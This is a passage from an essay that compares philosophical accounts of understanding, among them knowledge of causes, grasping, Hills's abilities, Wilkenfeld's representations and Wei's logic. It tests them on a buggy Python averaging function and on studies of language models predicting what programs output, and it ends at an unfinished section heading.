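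Khalifa answers that the two don't have the same propositional knowledge. The person who can handle the new question also knows that a pressure difference explains the flight of a hang-glider, so she knows more explanations. She probably also knows more about the link in the original explanation, such as which properties of the wing matter. Khalifa accepts that she has abilities the memoriser lacks, since all knowledge involves abilities, but he claims that understanding involves no abilities beyond the reliable ones involved in knowing a correct explanation.

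In the simplest propositional version, knowing that the house burned down because of faulty wiring is enough for understanding why it burned down. Khalifa also requires knowing the link between the wiring and the fire, and whether the son passes his test depends on what counts as knowing it. If it means knowing that damaged cables can overheat whatever is next to them, the son fails, and Khalifa no longer disagrees with Pritchard about him. If it only means knowing that there is some route from wiring to fire, the son passes, and so does the person who memorised the sentence about wings.

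Khalifa's later work, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, makes this less of an all-or-nothing choice. He distinguishes minimal understanding from an ideal that nobody could improve on, and says that context determines how close to the ideal someone must come before we say without qualification that they understand. For example, he knows that his car moves when he presses the pedal. When he is out driving, that counts as understanding why the car moves, but in the repair shop it doesn't. Understanding improves as someone grasps more of the correct explanations and how they are related, grasps the more important ones, or grasps them in more detail.

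### Accepting a cause and seeing what depends on it

Grimm also wants to keep the idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he doesn't think another proposition is what's missing. He rejects the house-fire argument's assumption that knowing a cause must consist in knowing that a sentence of the form "p because of q" is true.

Grimm's model is a priori knowledge, the kind we can have by thinking alone. Instead of adding 207 and 86 himself, someone may ask a friend, who tells him the answer is 293. He now knows a truth that couldn't have been otherwise, but only on her word. If she adds that 207 and 86 *necessarily* make 293, he can take her word for that too and be no closer to seeing it for himself. Grimm concludes that he still has to see that the two numbers couldn't have any other sum, and that accepting a further statement isn't what he lacks.

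The philosopher Laurence BonJour once assumed that a priori insight is always insight into the truth of some proposition, but he later called this assumption a serious mistake. He credited Paul Boghossian, who drew the lesson from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. In the dialogue, the Tortoise accepts every premise of an argument and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

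Grimm thinks "knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting a causal proposition on reliable grounds, such as the word of a fire chief. It can also mean grasping how two things depend on each other, so that one sees whether changing one would change the other. He calls this the modal model, because it concerns how things could have been as well as how they are. If the son merely accepts what the chief said, he has only the first kind of knowledge. He has the second kind, which amounts to understanding, if he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound.

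This is quite a low standard for understanding, and Grimm knows it. The fire chief can say what about the wiring started the fire, and the boy still can't. Grimm treats this as a difference of degree. When he chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, because he knows the cause is the onions and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. Someone who knows about the sulphur compounds that onions release understands it better, and could predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. But if we required the chemistry for any understanding at all, we would have to say why we don't also require the physics beneath it, and we would have to deny that people understand most of what they ordinarily think they do.

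Grimm also doubts whether anyone can know a cause without some sense that it made a difference. A boy who accepts "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" without that sense may only be repeating the words, or he may believe something else, such as that whatever the fire chief just said is true. If believing a "because" claim requires some sense that changing the cause would change the effect, then everyone who knows the cause has some understanding, and the counterexamples fail. Grimm leaves this question open, since his account holds either way.

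### The chemist who sends you to her colleague

Pritchard's chemist answers this last doubt well. A medieval alchemist who hears that oxygen caused a reaction may well not believe it in any serious sense, because he lacks the concept of oxygen. The chemist has the concept and a general idea of how introducing a gas could cause a reaction, so Pritchard can credit her with both belief and knowledge. But she doesn't grasp how the oxygen caused this reaction. If someone asked her, she couldn't explain it and would presumably send them to her colleague.

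Pritchard isn't persuaded by Grimm's onion example either. He thinks people would feel misled if Grimm told them he understood why his eyes were watering and then, when asked to explain, pointed at the chopping board. Pritchard agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and that a very rudimentary explanation of how onions make eyes water would provide a little of it, but he doesn't count having no explanation at all as a low degree of understanding.

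I find the onion case less clear than Pritchard does. If a doctor asks a patient whether he understands why his eyes have been watering, "yes, I was chopping onions" seems a good answer, because the doctor wants to know whether to look for an infection. The same answer is useless to someone who already knows about the onions. Sliwa and Khalifa would predict this variation. It doesn't refute Pritchard, who could say that the doctor was only asking whether the patient knows the cause, but it makes the onion example a weak basis for a general requirement.

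Pritchard has a stronger objection to the comparison with a priori knowledge. We can see by reasoning alone that 207 and 86 make 293, but nobody discovers by reasoning alone that oxygen causes a reaction, so it isn't obvious that the two kinds of "seeing" have much in common. He also questions whether either kind needs a non-propositional object. The chemist's colleague can say what would have happened at a higher pressure or with another gas mixed in, but perhaps she just knows those further facts. Pritchard accepts that someone who understands can say how things would have gone under different conditions, but he doubts that this supports Grimm's account over his own.

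Pritchard holds that understanding is a cognitive achievement, a success due mainly to the person's own intellectual abilities. An archer achieves something by hitting the target through skill, but not if a gust of wind blows a stray arrow back on course. The chemist's correct belief is mainly due to her colleague's abilities, so it isn't her achievement.

Xingming Hu (2019), in *Is Knowledge of Causes Sufficient for Understanding?*, defends the traditional account against the charge that it leaves out grasping. Hu argues that on either of two recent accounts of grasping, anyone who knows that Y caused X already has at least a rudimentary understanding of why X occurred. Pritchard would have to say that neither account captures the kind of grip he has in mind, so the dispute depends largely on what grasping is. Hannon argues that even if the counterexamples succeed, they show only that understanding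 why isn't propositional knowledge. It could still be another kind of knowledge, such as know-how.

### A diagnosis without the code

Programs are a good place to test these views because the story of how the cause produced the effect has a natural stopping point. One can always ask for more detail about the fire, from the wiring to the heat to the chemistry of burning wood, but the story about `mean_positive` is complete once we have said how the misplaced line makes `count` too large for the division. Someone who then asks why `+=` adds is asking about Python, not this bug. So Pritchard's demand for an explanatory story is easier to state for code, and Grimm's worry that we would have to go all the way down to physics is less serious.

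Suppose that language models can know things, and consider two of them. One is a support assistant that answers customers' questions from a list of known bugs and has never had access to the source code. Its only note on `mean_positive` is a reliable engineer's diagnosis that the function returned 3.33 because the count line is outside the `if`. It can only repeat this diagnosis. The other model is a code reviewer that can see the function. It can say that the bug does no harm when every number is positive, that changing -2 to -7 would not change the result, and that moving the count line inside the `if` would give 5.

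| Version of the account | Support assistant | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple propositional version | Understands why | Understands why |
| Sliwa | Understands a little at most; whether that is enough depends on the context | Understands much better, because it knows more |
| Khalifa | Has minimal understanding at most, depending on how much of the link it must know | Understands better, because it knows the link and more of what follows from it |
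| Grimm | Doesn't understand if it merely accepts the diagnosis; understands a little if it sees that moving the line would change the result | Understands, if its answers come from seeing what depends on what |
| Pritchard | Doesn't understand, because it can't say how the line's position produced 3.33 | Understands, if it can say how and its success is mainly due to its own abilities |

The simple propositional version is too generous to be much use. It implies that both models fully understand why the function returned 3.33, although nobody would let the assistant attempt the repair. Sliwa's version handles this better. The assistant knows enough to tell a customer that the fault is in the software and not in her data, and if that is all anyone wants from it, there may be no harm in saying that it understands the problem. When the question is who should fix the function, the same knowledge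 is far from enough.

The assistant example is slightly artificial because the function is so short that most current models could guess the rest from its name and the diagnosis. A more realistic case is a large codebase, where a model may repeat an engineer's correct diagnosis of a fault that spans several files the model has never read. The model may know programming in general very well, as the chemist knew chemistry, and still have no idea how that fault led to that failure.

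Suppose the engineer now adds the reviewer's three observations to the assistant's notes, so that the assistant can repeat everything the reviewer said. If it knows them, Sliwa and Khalifa should say that it understands more with each addition. Grimm can reply that the assistant, like the Tortoise, has accepted one statement after another and may still not see how the result depends on the list.

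A question that isn't in the notes would help to tell the two models apart. For the list [4, -2, 6, -1], the faulty function would divide 10 by 4 and return 2.5. The reviewer can work this out, but the assistant has no entry for it. If the assistant can only repeat its entries, it can't answer, like the person who memorised the sentence about wings. Khalifa can accept this test as readily as Grimm, because he thinks that someone who can explain new cases knows more explanations. They would agree that the reviewer should do the repair, but disagree about whether its advantage is knowing more facts or seeing how the facts depend on one another.

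## What does an explanatory grasp add to knowing the cause?

Defenders of the explanatory-grasp account agree that a support assistant doesn't understand why `mean_positive` returned 3.33 if it can only repeat an engineer's diagnosis. Some think it also needs a particular kind of information. Others think it needs certain abilities, or an internal representation of the function that it can alter and reason with. If it only needs information, the engineer could give it that understanding by writing a better note.

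### A story about how

Pritchard thinks that someone who understands an event must have a sound explanatory story of how cause and effect are related, but he says little about what such a story must contain. In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler uses a distinction from the philosopher Bradford Skow to make this requirement more precise. Suppose Suzy threw a rock because Billy had been ignoring her. We can ask why Billy was ignoring her, which takes us further back in time. We can also ask what his ignoring her had to do with her throwing the rock, which Skow calls a vertical follow-up question. Lawler proposes that an explanatory story is essentially an answer to a vertical question.

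For `mean_positive`, we could ask why the count line was outside the `if`, and the answer might be that the programmer pressed backspace one time too many. The vertical question is how the line's position led to the result of 3.33. The line also ran for -2, so the function divided 10 by 3 instead of by 2.

People can know a cause without being able to answer the vertical question of how it produced its effect, even when they found the cause themselves. Lawler imagines a scientist who uses reliable methods to establish that oxygen caused a reaction, but has only hypotheses about how. Programmers were in a similar position when delta debugging showed that the characters "+1.0" made a compiler crash, because that result alone didn't show how an addition could do so.

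Grimm suspects that nobody really believes a "because" claim without some sense of what would have happened otherwise. Lawler replies that people know the financial crisis of 2007–2008 happened partly because a housing bubble burst, though most of them couldn't say how changes in the bubble would have changed the crisis. Some effects would also have happened without their actual cause. If Anne shoots Carl, and Bob would have shot him otherwise, Carl still died because Anne shot him. A program may likewise read a setting from one file and fall back on an identical copy if that file is missing. When the first file is present, the setting comes from it, even though deleting it would change nothing. Grimm could answer that changing the value in the file would still have made a difference, but this answer requires more careful what-if questions than "what if the cause had been absent?"

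### Does understanding have to be an achievement?

Pritchard calls understanding a cognitive achievement, by which he means a success that comes from one's own ability and involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. Sherlock Holmes's noticing a clue qualifies even if it looks effortless, because the ease comes from his training, whereas seeing a cup in good light does not. A person can learn a cause by trusting an expert, but Pritchard thinks that understanding it requires piecing together an explanatory story for oneself.

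Carter and Gordon object that understanding is often easy, as when someone notices that a tumble dryer stopped because it was unplugged. Lawler defends Pritchard by replying that the person is using knowledge of plugs, cables and electricity, and that someone who was only just learning how dryers work would find it harder. Likewise, an experienced programmer who spots the misplaced count line at a glance is using a good deal of ability.

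Lawler's own, more damaging objection is that understanding why something happened isn't always an achievement in Pritchard's sense. Pritchard accepts that even a rudimentary story can give someone limited understanding. Suppose a reliable friend tells Tina that chopping onions releases an irritant gas, which stimulates tears. Tina gets the whole story from her friend and only has to follow a slightly complicated sentence. In other cases there is hardly anything to piece together, as when a father sees his son knock over a glass and understands why there is milk on the floor.

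This applies to `mean_positive` too, because the story about the bug is roughly as short as the one about onions. A model could learn from an engineer's note that the line also runs for -2, which makes the function divide by 3. It would then have a sound story without having worked anything out. Pritchard's argument is more plausible for long explanations, and Lawler allows that these may be different. If a fault passes through a dozen files, an engineer can describe every step correctly and the listener may still not see how the steps fit together.

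Lawler therefore keeps Pritchard's requirement that one have a story but drops the claim that having one is always an achievement. For Lawler, knowing why requires the information that the effect depends on the cause, and understanding why also requires information about the facts or principles that connect them. Khalifa's version of the knowledge-of-causes account is similar, since it requires knowing the link between cause and effect, but Lawler allows for further requirements, such as abilities.

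### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills thinks extra information isn't enough for understanding, because someone could have it and still lack the judgment to reach correct new conclusions about related cases. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, say such a person has "inert knowledge", meaning the person knows the propositions without really seeing what follows from them.

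The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six abilities that Hills requires for understanding why p, where q is the reason. Two of them concern a similar case with a different fact p′ and a different reason q′. In our example, p is that the function returned 3.33, and q is the position of the count line. For the similar case, suppose a function called `mean_even` should return the average of the even numbers in a list, which is 3 for [2, 3, 4].

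| Ability | In the example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of p | Follow an engineer's account of the bug |
| Explain p in one's own words | Describe the bug without copying that account |
| Infer p from q | Work out from the line's position that [4, -2, 6] gives 3.33 |
| Infer p′ from q′ | Work out that `mean_even` returns 2 for [2, 3, 4] if its count line is outside the `if` |
| Given p, supply q | Trace the 3.33 to the count line |
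| Given p′, supply q′ | Work out what is wrong when `mean_even` returns 4.5 for [2, 3, 4] |

Someone who had only memorised the diagnosis of `mean_positive` would get the last task wrong, because the bug is now in the line that adds to `total`, not the count line. The `total` line is outside the `if`, so the function adds all three numbers to get 9 and divides by 2.

Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others as well. But the abilities may not go beyond knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding: not know-how* that they are the same kind of cognitive abilities involved in ordinary knowledge that something is true. If she is right, Khalifa could accept everything in the table and still say that understanding is knowing an explanation.

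### Wilkenfeld's manipulable representations

On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, someone understands a thing if they have a mental representation of it that they could modify in useful ways. For example, a programmer can imagine the count line inside the `if`, follow the altered loop and conclude that the function would return 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilkenfeld thinks this ability includes correcting small mistakes in the representation and using it to judge similar cases. How much of the ability someone needs depends on the context, so a student may count as understanding a historical period in an introductory class but not in front of a panel of experts.

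This is mainly an account of objectual understanding, while Hills's is an account of understanding why, so the two aren't direct rivals. But someone with a good enough representation of `mean_positive` would normally also understand why it returned 3.33. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) combines elements of both accounts, and holds that we understand a phenomenon by building mental models and drawing inferences from the explanations we receive.

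One objection to Wilkenfeld is that a delusion can be internally consistent and easy to reason with. A programmer who thinks Python ignores indentation could have a consistent representation of `mean_positive` in which the function returns 5. Wilkenfeld therefore seems to also need to require that the representation be mostly accurate.

Christoph Kelp objects that an omniscient being would understand everything even if it were entirely passive and never manipulated a representation. This objection seems weaker, because Wilkenfeld only requires the ability to manipulate one. A sleeping programmer still understands her code. If the omniscient being couldn't draw an inference even when it needed to, it would be much less obvious that it understood anything.

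### Where Hills and Wilkenfeld disagree about machines

The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion about people, since a programmer who can imagine a changed loop can generally say something about it. They may lead to different conclusions about a machine. A model could read a program and a list, track `total` and `count` internally, and adjust correctly whenever someone moves a line, yet output only a number. It couldn't follow or give an explanation, so Hills would say it doesn't understand why the function returned 3.33. Wilkenfeld could say it understands the function, at least when predicting outputs is what matters.

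Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that it understands the state of the board, because changing its internal representation of the board systematically changes its predicted moves. Othello-GPT produces only moves, so it can't explain anything in words. It is a good but uncertain candidate for understanding on Wilkenfeld's account, which requires that the system itself be able to modify the representation and draw useful inferences from the result. In this case, researchers made the changes.

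The opposite case is a machine that answers every question from a store of prepared explanations. As long as the store never ran out, the machine would appear to have all six of Hills's abilities. On Wilkenfeld's account, it wouldn't understand, because it has no modifiable representation of the function.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld would narrow this disagreement by arguing that even Hills's account seems to require a representation, because offering an explanation apparently requires representing how the thing fits into a network of explanations. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, bring Wilkenfeld closer to Hills instead. They note that Wilkenfeld declines to specify what structure the representations must have, conclude that his definition doesn't depend on a system's internal structure, and propose to measure understanding of algorithms with tasks of increasing difficulty.

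Their reading makes Wilkenfeld's account much easier to test, but it risks leaving the representation with no explanatory role. If whatever produces good answers counts as a representation, the vast store of prepared explanations has one too. If holding and updating the right values is enough, the Python interpreter also has one, since it stores `total` and `count` and changes them at every step. Wilkenfeld could reply that the interpreter can't reason from a wrong output back to the fault, or notice that it has the wrong program. But then those abilities, rather than the representation, distinguish a programmer from the interpreter.

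### A second explanation

The logician Yu Wei treats the difference between knowing why and understanding why as a difference in how many explanations one has. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives a formula for each. The first comes from a logic of knowing why by Xu, Wang and Studer, and the second from Wei's own work in 2024, which drew on Lawler. Let *t* : *p* mean that *t* is an explanation of *p*, let K mean that the agent knows what follows, and let ∃ mean "there is". Then:

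- knowing why *p*: ∃*t* K(*t* : *p*)
- understanding why *p*: ∃*t*₁ ∃*t*₂ K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*))

To know why *p*, the agent has to know of some *t* that it explains *p*. To understand why *p*, the agent has to know of some *t*₂ that it explains why *t*₁ explains *p*. For `mean_positive`:

- *p* = the function returned 3.33 for [4, -2, 6]
- *t*₁ = the count line is outside the `if`
- *t*₂ = a line outside the `if` runs for every number, so `count` was 3 instead of 2 when the function divided 10 by it

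So *t*₂ answers the vertical question about what the line's position had to do with the output. The support assistant satisfies only the first formula. A programmer who knows only that there is a bug somewhere doesn't satisfy even that one. She knows K ∃*t* (*t* : *p*), that some explanation exists. But Wei's formulas put ∃ before K, so a single explanation has to work in every situation she can't rule out, and the count line is at fault in some of those situations and the division in others.

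The 2026 version replaces the nested explanations with grades. Uᵢⁿ *p* means that agent *i* understands why *p* at level *n*. To do so, the agent must know that *p*, and the same explanation of grade *n* or higher must be available in every situation the agent can't rule out. Level 1, which Wei now calls minimal understanding, is the same as knowing why in the earlier logic. Level 2 is ordinary understanding, higher levels can represent scientific understanding, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite level.

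If two agents both know that *p*, the one who reaches the higher level understands why *p* better. Suppose a customer has only seen the 3.33, the assistant can name the cause, and a code reviewer can also say how it led to the result. We could put them at levels 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Vague diagnoses get low grades. For example, if we combine two grade 1 explanations into "either the count line or the division", the result gets grade 0, which isn't enough even for minimal understanding.

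### Does the demand for explanations ever end?

Under the two-explanation formula, someone who knows *t*₁ still needs to know *t*₂, but they don't need to understand why *t*₂ is correct. If they did, they would also need a *t*₃ to explain that, and so on forever. This leaves open why knowledge alone is enough for *t*₂ when it wasn't for *t*₁.

One answer is that *t*₂ supplies a specific missing piece, after which there may be nothing left to ask. Only someone who can't divide would need to ask what dividing 10 by 3 has to do with 3.33. A beginner who doesn't know that indentation determines what belongs to the `if` would need one more step than an experienced programmer. So the number of steps depends on the person, but the story about a program has a natural stopping point, unlike the story about a fire.

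Another answer is that more statements won't help someone who can't use the ones they already have. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, for example, accepts every premise he is given but still doesn't accept the conclusion. This answer supports Hills's view, because it makes understanding depend on being able to reason with an explanation, however many steps it has.

### What if someone memorises the second explanation?

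Suppose the engineer adds *t*₂ to the assistant's notes. If the assistant can know things by reading notes, it now satisfies Wei's formula for understanding why. Lawler can accept this, since she thinks people can learn simple explanatory stories from others. But anyone who thought repeating *t*₁ wasn't understanding will probably think the same about repeating both *t*₁ and *t*₂.

How serious this is depends on whether the assistant knows *t*₂ or only stores the words. To know it, the assistant has to understand what it means for a line to run for every number. Someone who understands that, and can add and divide, should have little trouble working out that [4, -2, 6, -1] gives 2.5. For a bug this small, it is hard to know *t*₂ and be unable to use it, so an assistant that repeats *t*₂ but fails on the new list may never have known it.

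This defence is much weaker when the explanation is long. Someone could learn a hundred true statements about how a fault spreads through a codebase, understand each one, and still fail to put them together. Wei's logic can't easily represent this person, because its agents know everything that follows logically from what they know. Logics of knowledge often make this simplification, but it leaves out the kind of failure that makes people doubt that memorising is enough.

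Hills's account handles this case better, since the abilities it requires extend to similar cases. The engineer could write notes for `mean_even` and a hundred other functions, but not for every program someone might ask about. It is hard to decide how similar the cases must be. Almost any variation on `mean_positive` would be too easy for a good programmer, while failing to diagnose a fault in an operating system wouldn't show that someone misunderstood `mean_positive`.

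### Do degrees of understanding settle the dispute?

Wei's levels make Sliwa and Khalifa's disagreement with Pritchard about the son in the house fire look small. They can all agree that the support assistant is at level 1 and the code reviewer at level 2. Sliwa and Khalifa can say that level 1 is already some understanding, while Pritchard can say that understanding starts at level 2. If they agree about everything each system knows and can do, they seem to disagree only about where to start using the word "understanding", and Chalmers's test would classify their dispute as verbal.

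The disagreement with Hills is harder to resolve. She thinks two people could know all the same facts about a bug but differ in how well they understand it, because only one of them can reason well about new cases. Khalifa would answer that the better reasoner knows more explanations. Placing both people on a scale of understanding doesn't settle whether the scale measures knowledge or ability, and Wei deliberately lets whoever applies the logic decide what makes one standard higher than another.

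A single scale also hides some differences. One programmer may know exactly how Python executes the loop, while another knows less about that but sees more quickly which changes to the function would matter. Wei's logic can only rank one above the other or treat them as equal, but it might be more informative to say what each can do.

### A checklist for the 3.33

The accounts require different things of anyone, human or machine, who is supposed to understand why `mean_positive` returned 3.33 for [4, -2, 6]:

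| Account | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes, simplest version | Know that the function returned 3.33 because the count line is outside the `if` |
| Pritchard | Have a sound story of how the line's position led to 3.33, and have it mainly through one's own ability |
| Lawler | Know the cause and what connects it to the result, namely that the line also ran for -2 and so made `count` 3; learning this from someone else is allowed |
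| Hills | Follow and give the explanation, reason from the fault to the output and back, and do the same for similar programs such as `mean_even` |
| Wilkenfeld | Have a representation of the function that one could alter, for example by moving the count line, to reach correct conclusions that matter in the context |
| Wei's two-explanation formula | Know a second explanation, of why the line's position explains the 3.33 |
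| Wei's graded version | Know that the function returned 3.33 and have an explanation that meets the chosen standard, which is level 2 for ordinary understanding |

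## Is predicting what a program does enough for understanding it?

On the predictive account, anyone who can reliably say what `mean_positive` will return understands it, even if they couldn't point to the misplaced line. Nearly every other account so far requires some grasp of why it returned 3.33. A correct prediction for a single list could be a lucky guess, so a serious version of the predictive account requires correct predictions for lists the person has never seen, and preferably for altered versions of the function too.

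### The case for prediction

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in timing. If an astronomer deduces an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, the deduction is a prediction before the eclipse and an explanation afterward.

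Programs fit this picture better than most of nature does. The rules of Python serve as the laws, the function's text and the list [4, -2, 6] are the conditions, and the result, 10/3, follows exactly. The same deduction predicts the result before the program runs and explains it afterwards.

Hempel's thesis is that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that any adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The predictive account depends on something like the second claim, but Hempel later defended only the first with confidence.

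Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks connect understanding with a looser kind of prediction. In their view, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Similarly, a programmer can see that adding another negative number to [4, -2, 6] will move the result further below 5, before working out that adding -1 gives 2.5.

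Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that language models need understanding to predict text well. In his example, a model would have to follow the plot and clues of a detective novel to predict the name of the culprit when the detective is about to reveal it. The same argument applies to code. Tutorials and forum posts often show a program followed by its output. A list of common phrases would be little help in predicting the outputs of thousands of different programs, but working out what each program does would help.

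*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a simpler example. A model encounters many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and it predicts the text that follows them more accurately if it connects them all to the same bridge.

This argument shows only that modelling whatever produced the text would help a model predict. Shortcuts help too, and training reinforces whatever improves prediction. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests found that they hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics.

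Sutskever's argument doesn't really support the predictive account either. In it, good prediction is a sign of something else, a model of what produced the text. If understanding were only predicting well, nobody would need to add that prediction requires such a model.

### Barometers and tables

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Similarly, suppose code outside `mean_positive` logs a warning whenever a list contains a negative number. A user who has noticed the pattern can predict from the warning that the average will be wrong, but the warning doesn't cause the error, so turning it off wouldn't correct the average.

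Posner and colleagues also recall the standard example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow as easily as the length from the height, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Deductions about a program can also go from effect to cause, as we saw with `total` and `count`.

A defender of the predictive account can answer both examples by requiring correct predictions about what happens after a change. The user who relies on the warning will predict wrongly once somebody switches the warning off, and someone who thinks the shadow determines the height will be surprised when a cloud removes the shadow and the height stays the same. This is a good answer, but it makes the predictive account look a lot like the view that understanding means being able to answer what-if questions.

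The look-up table that Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe scores higher than their equation for falling objects. The usual reply is that the table fails for any time that isn't in it, but the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose table has no such gaps. It holds a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length, and the machine finds each reply by looking up the conversation so far. Block argued that this machine would behave intelligently without being intelligent, and most people would also deny that it understood anything.

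The reply about new inputs can't refute Block's example, because no input is new to his machine, but it does make the example irrelevant in practice. A table of what `mean_positive` returns for every list of ten whole numbers between -100 and 100 would need about 10²³ entries, and it would still fail on a list of eleven. If a system gives the right answers for randomly chosen lists, we can be confident it isn't using a table.

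Language models may still work partly like lookup tables. According to *Mechanistic Indicators*, they memorise some training text word for word and rely on shallow correlations, alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network can spend a long time in training apparently memorising its examples, then abruptly start to handle new ones, usually while its internal complexity falls.

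### The Python interpreter

The Python interpreter is a harder case than Block's machine. It always gives the right output, yet few people would credit it with understanding the 3.33. It is a fairly small program with no table of answers, and it handles new inputs correctly. If we move the count line, it also returns the correct output of the altered function.

This seems to refute the predictive account, and it may also refute the view that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions. Chen, Grimm and colleagues report that for Woodward, "seeing" how things are connected comes down to having that ability. The interpreter appears to have it too, since we can get the answer to any such question by changing the list or the code and running the function again.

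One could reply that the interpreter executes the function and doesn't predict anything. Someone can find out how long a ball takes to fall from a roof by dropping one and timing it, but this doesn't show that they understand gravity. However, a programmer who traces the loop on paper does much the same as the interpreter, only more slowly, and so does a model that writes out every state in its chain of thought. If execution doesn't count as prediction, their tracing may not either. Perhaps we should accept that it doesn't. A student can apply Python's rules line by line, arrive at 3.33 and have no idea why it isn't 5.

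The interpreter also doesn't select a cause. It computes the result for whatever list and code it receives, and somebody else has to think of moving the count line. Zeller's delta debugging automates much of this selection, but few people would say that his software understood the compiler whose crash it traced. Even if we added selection to the requirements, a machine could meet them without most people saying it understood the program.

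A final reply is that the interpreter doesn't understand the program because it can't give explanations. Hills can use this reply because her account requires that ability, but a defender of the predictive account can't, since that account was meant to define understanding without it.

A better defence of what-if accounts is that many what-if questions are general, while each run answers a question about only one list and one version of the code. For example, someone might ask whether the bug could ever make the average too high. It can't, because the bug multiplies the correct average by the share of the numbers that are positive, which is never more than 1. The interpreter could run the function on a billion lists without proving this. It also fails the test that de Regt and Dieks propose, because it can recognise a consequence only by exact calculation.

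If the what-if questions include general ones, the interpreter isn't a counterexample to accounts based on them. The predictive account can be defended in the same way, but it then requires seeing how the output depends on the list, which is close to what Grimm means by grasping a dependence. But some software can prove general facts about programs, for example that a certain loop always ends, and people who deny that an interpreter understands may also deny that this software does. They would then need to add a further condition, such as being able to explain the proof.

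### How well models predict outputs without running the code

The interpreter gets its outputs by following exact rules that its programmers wrote. A language model has to learn to do this from examples, and for a long time models were bad at it. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave a Google model with 137 billion parameters the code of short Python functions and asked it what they would return. It was right 16.4% of the time. It did better, at 27.2%, when it saw two examples of inputs and outputs but no code, which suggests that it was hardly using the code. Its accuracy stayed below 29% with every prompt tested. Yet the same model could write a working program for about 60% of the problems in the collection, given 80 attempts at each.

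Austin and colleagues thought a model must be able to predict what programs output on simple inputs before we can claim that it "understands" the programs it writes. This is weaker than the predictive account, on which this ability is enough for understanding.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the outputs of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. A good programmer could work through each function in about a minute without taking notes. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step. A second task gives the model an output and asks for an input that would produce it. GPT-4 succeeded on 67% of these directly and 75% with reasoning. An interpreter can't do this second task by itself, because it needs candidate inputs to run.

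Two years later, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* that two of the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each predicted 99% of the outputs in the original test correctly. The researchers then generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. On these inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. On 97% of the functions, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the correct output for every input, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2.

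So two models with the same score differed greatly on new inputs, where a table of answers would fail. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions to consider data types and possible errors, GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs also dropped, from 99% to 76%. This may be because it had learned the published questions in their published form, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Even 80% on new inputs is far more than memorised answers could account for. GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when the researchers rewrote the code without changing its behaviour.

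Some of GPT-5.2's failures had more to do with the prompt than the code. When an input made a function stop with an error, the model identified the right error only 15% of the time under the standard prompt, which asks for a value. This rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned that errors were possible.

Longer runs are harder. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each case has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. In one example, the same loop runs 5 times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. They also asked for the values of several variables at a chosen point inside the loop and just after it. The models couldn't run code or use other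 tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop (longer run) | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop (longer run) | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The drop may not be due only to the longer runs, because the longer inputs also changed the values and sometimes the path through the program. The scores also don't show how the model found its answers. As Chen, Bucur and colleagues point out, it might follow the updates one by one, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm.

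The differences between the columns matter for any claim about what "the model" understands. With minimal reasoning, the model has to answer almost immediately and gets more than half of even the short runs wrong, but it is right nine times out of ten when it writes out its steps.

The longer runs raise another problem for the predictive account. Very few programmers could track several variables through 1,002 passes of a loop without a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that the others didn't understand the loop, especially if they could say what it computes and why. Exact prediction therefore isn't necessary for understanding, at least when the run is long. Failure on a five-step run is much better evidence against understanding, so the prerequisite that Austin and colleagues proposed, which is limited to simple inputs, is more reasonable than a demand for perfect execution.

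### Training a model to imitate the interpreter

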